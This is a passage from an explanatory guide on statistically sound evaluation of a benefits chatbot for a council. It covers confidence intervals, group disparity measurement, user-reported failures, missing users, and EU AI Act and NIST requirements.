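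*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a chatbot gets 50 out of 50 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the chatbot were certain to answer every question correctly. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 93% to 100%. For 45 out of 50, it runs from 79% to 96%.

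They also warn that related questions aren't independent. If the council asks 200 questions in five wordings each, it gets 1,000 answers, but all five versions of a question may be easy for the chatbot, or all five may be hard. In the extreme case where the chatbot always gets all five right or all five wrong, the margin of error is about 4 points, the same as for 200 questions, rather than the 2 points for 1,000 independent answers.

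Asking the same questions in two dialects, however, lets the council compare the answers question by question. Suppose the chatbot answers 180 of 200 questions correctly in standard English and 168 in a dialect, a gap of 6 percentage points. If these were separate sets of questions, the margin of error would be 6.6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If they are the same questions, and the chatbot answered 14 correctly only in standard English and 2 only in the dialect, the margin is 3.8 points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

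Worst-group accuracy can also be misleading when there are many small groups, because some group will score badly by chance even if the chatbot serves every group equally well. The last column below is calculated for 20 groups, each with a true accuracy of 90%.

| Test questions per group | Margin of error for one group | Average score of the lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 81% |
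| 200 | 4.2 points | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 88% |

With 50 questions per group, the council would typically find a group that seemed 9 points worse off than it was. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed by proof and simulation that common measures exaggerate the differences between groups. A council that compared 40 languages and 15 age groups might conclude that its chatbot treats languages less equally than age groups only because there were more languages.

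They offer a correction for one such measure, the variance of the groups' scores:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

The standard error is the square root in the margin formula. For 20 equally served groups of 50, the expected observed variance is 0.0018, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 4 points from the average. The average squared standard error is also about 0.0018, so the correction removes nearly all of the apparent inequality. Lum and colleagues applied a version of this method to a model that predicted incomes from census data, and some differences between races and age groups no longer looked statistically certain.

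Some groups are too small for a test to show a disparity. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many people are needed to detect one when a system approves or refuses applications. If the system refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If it refuses 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to meet the same standard, even if all its members are refused.

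A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't show that a small group gets equal treatment. Dropping small groups from the analysis would be worse, as Lum and colleagues point out, because their members are often marginalised already. The council can instead write extra test questions for these groups. The test set doesn't have to match the population, because the council can weight each group's score by its share of residents when calculating the average.

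### Failures that logs don't show

After release, the council will have conversation logs and perhaps star ratings. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that also collects users' accounts of what they were trying to do and how it went. In a two-week trial, 25 college students provided 194 usable reports on their conversations with ChatGPT.

The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, but 23% of the conversations had failed, according to the students. In one conversation with no sign of failure in the log, the student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, but noted that about 10% of the information was wrong, including some citations.

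A council also shouldn't count long conversations as a success, though they could look like a sign of interest. Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. This doesn't prove that follow-up messages cause failure, since harder tasks probably need more of them.

The students chose which conversations to report, so 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. Ojewale and colleagues also argue that most of the failures were recognisable only with the students' notes. That is plausible, but the researchers read the notes before the conversations. It would have been better to have other people look for failures in the conversations without seeing the notes.

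Users' reports also miss some errors, because somebody who believes a wrong answer will report a success. The council could have benefits advisers check a random sample of conversations, and it could later ask some users whether their claims succeeded. Tan and colleagues suggest feedback forms and panels of community members, whose findings can lead to new tests.

### People who no longer appear in the data

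Badly served users may leave, and the records then no longer show how the system fails them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that when data selectively leaves people out, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about who is missing and why.

Suppose 100 speakers of a dialect try the chatbot, and it fails 30 of them. Of the 70 people it helped, 60 fill in a survey, but only 5 of the other 30 do. The survey shows a failure rate of 5 in 65, or 8%, when the true rate is 30%. Weighting this group's 65 responses to count as 100 leaves the rate at 8%. To correct the estimate, the council would have to know how much a failure reduces the chance of a response.

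The council can ask for feedback at the end of the first conversation and contact a random sample of people who never came back. It can also compare the chatbot's users with the people who claim benefits by phone or in person. Rerunning the original test questions after every update is useful too, because they still include the language of people who have left.

### The decision to deploy

An organisation can release a system for only some uses. If the chatbot meets its thresholds for questions about documents but not for questions about eligibility, the council could release it for document questions and send eligibility questions to staff. Tan and colleagues propose that developers, a separate compliance team and, in regulated industries, an outside regulator each run their own tests. Regulators should keep theirs hidden, so that developers can't tune a system to pass them.

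It is less clear how often unreliability stops organisations from using AI. Tocchetti and colleagues call weak robustness a key issue that impedes large-scale adoption, but they assume this, since their review covers technical research and not organisations' decisions. A survey could provide better evidence by asking organisations that had considered a system why they held back, and listing unreliability separately from cost, lack of skills and legal concerns.

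The law may partly determine how a system is tested. The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. A chatbot that assessed claims would probably fall into this category, while one that only explained the rules might not. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state how accurate their systems are, examine the training and test data for bias, and monitor the systems after release. If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, the kind of feedback loop behind disparity amplification.

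The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions. A council in the EU should check the current text before planning around either date.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations test systems before deployment, in conditions similar to real use, and regularly afterwards. It also recommends that they evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Neither the Act nor the framework sets a general minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, so the council would still have to agree on those figures with the people who will depend on the chatbot.
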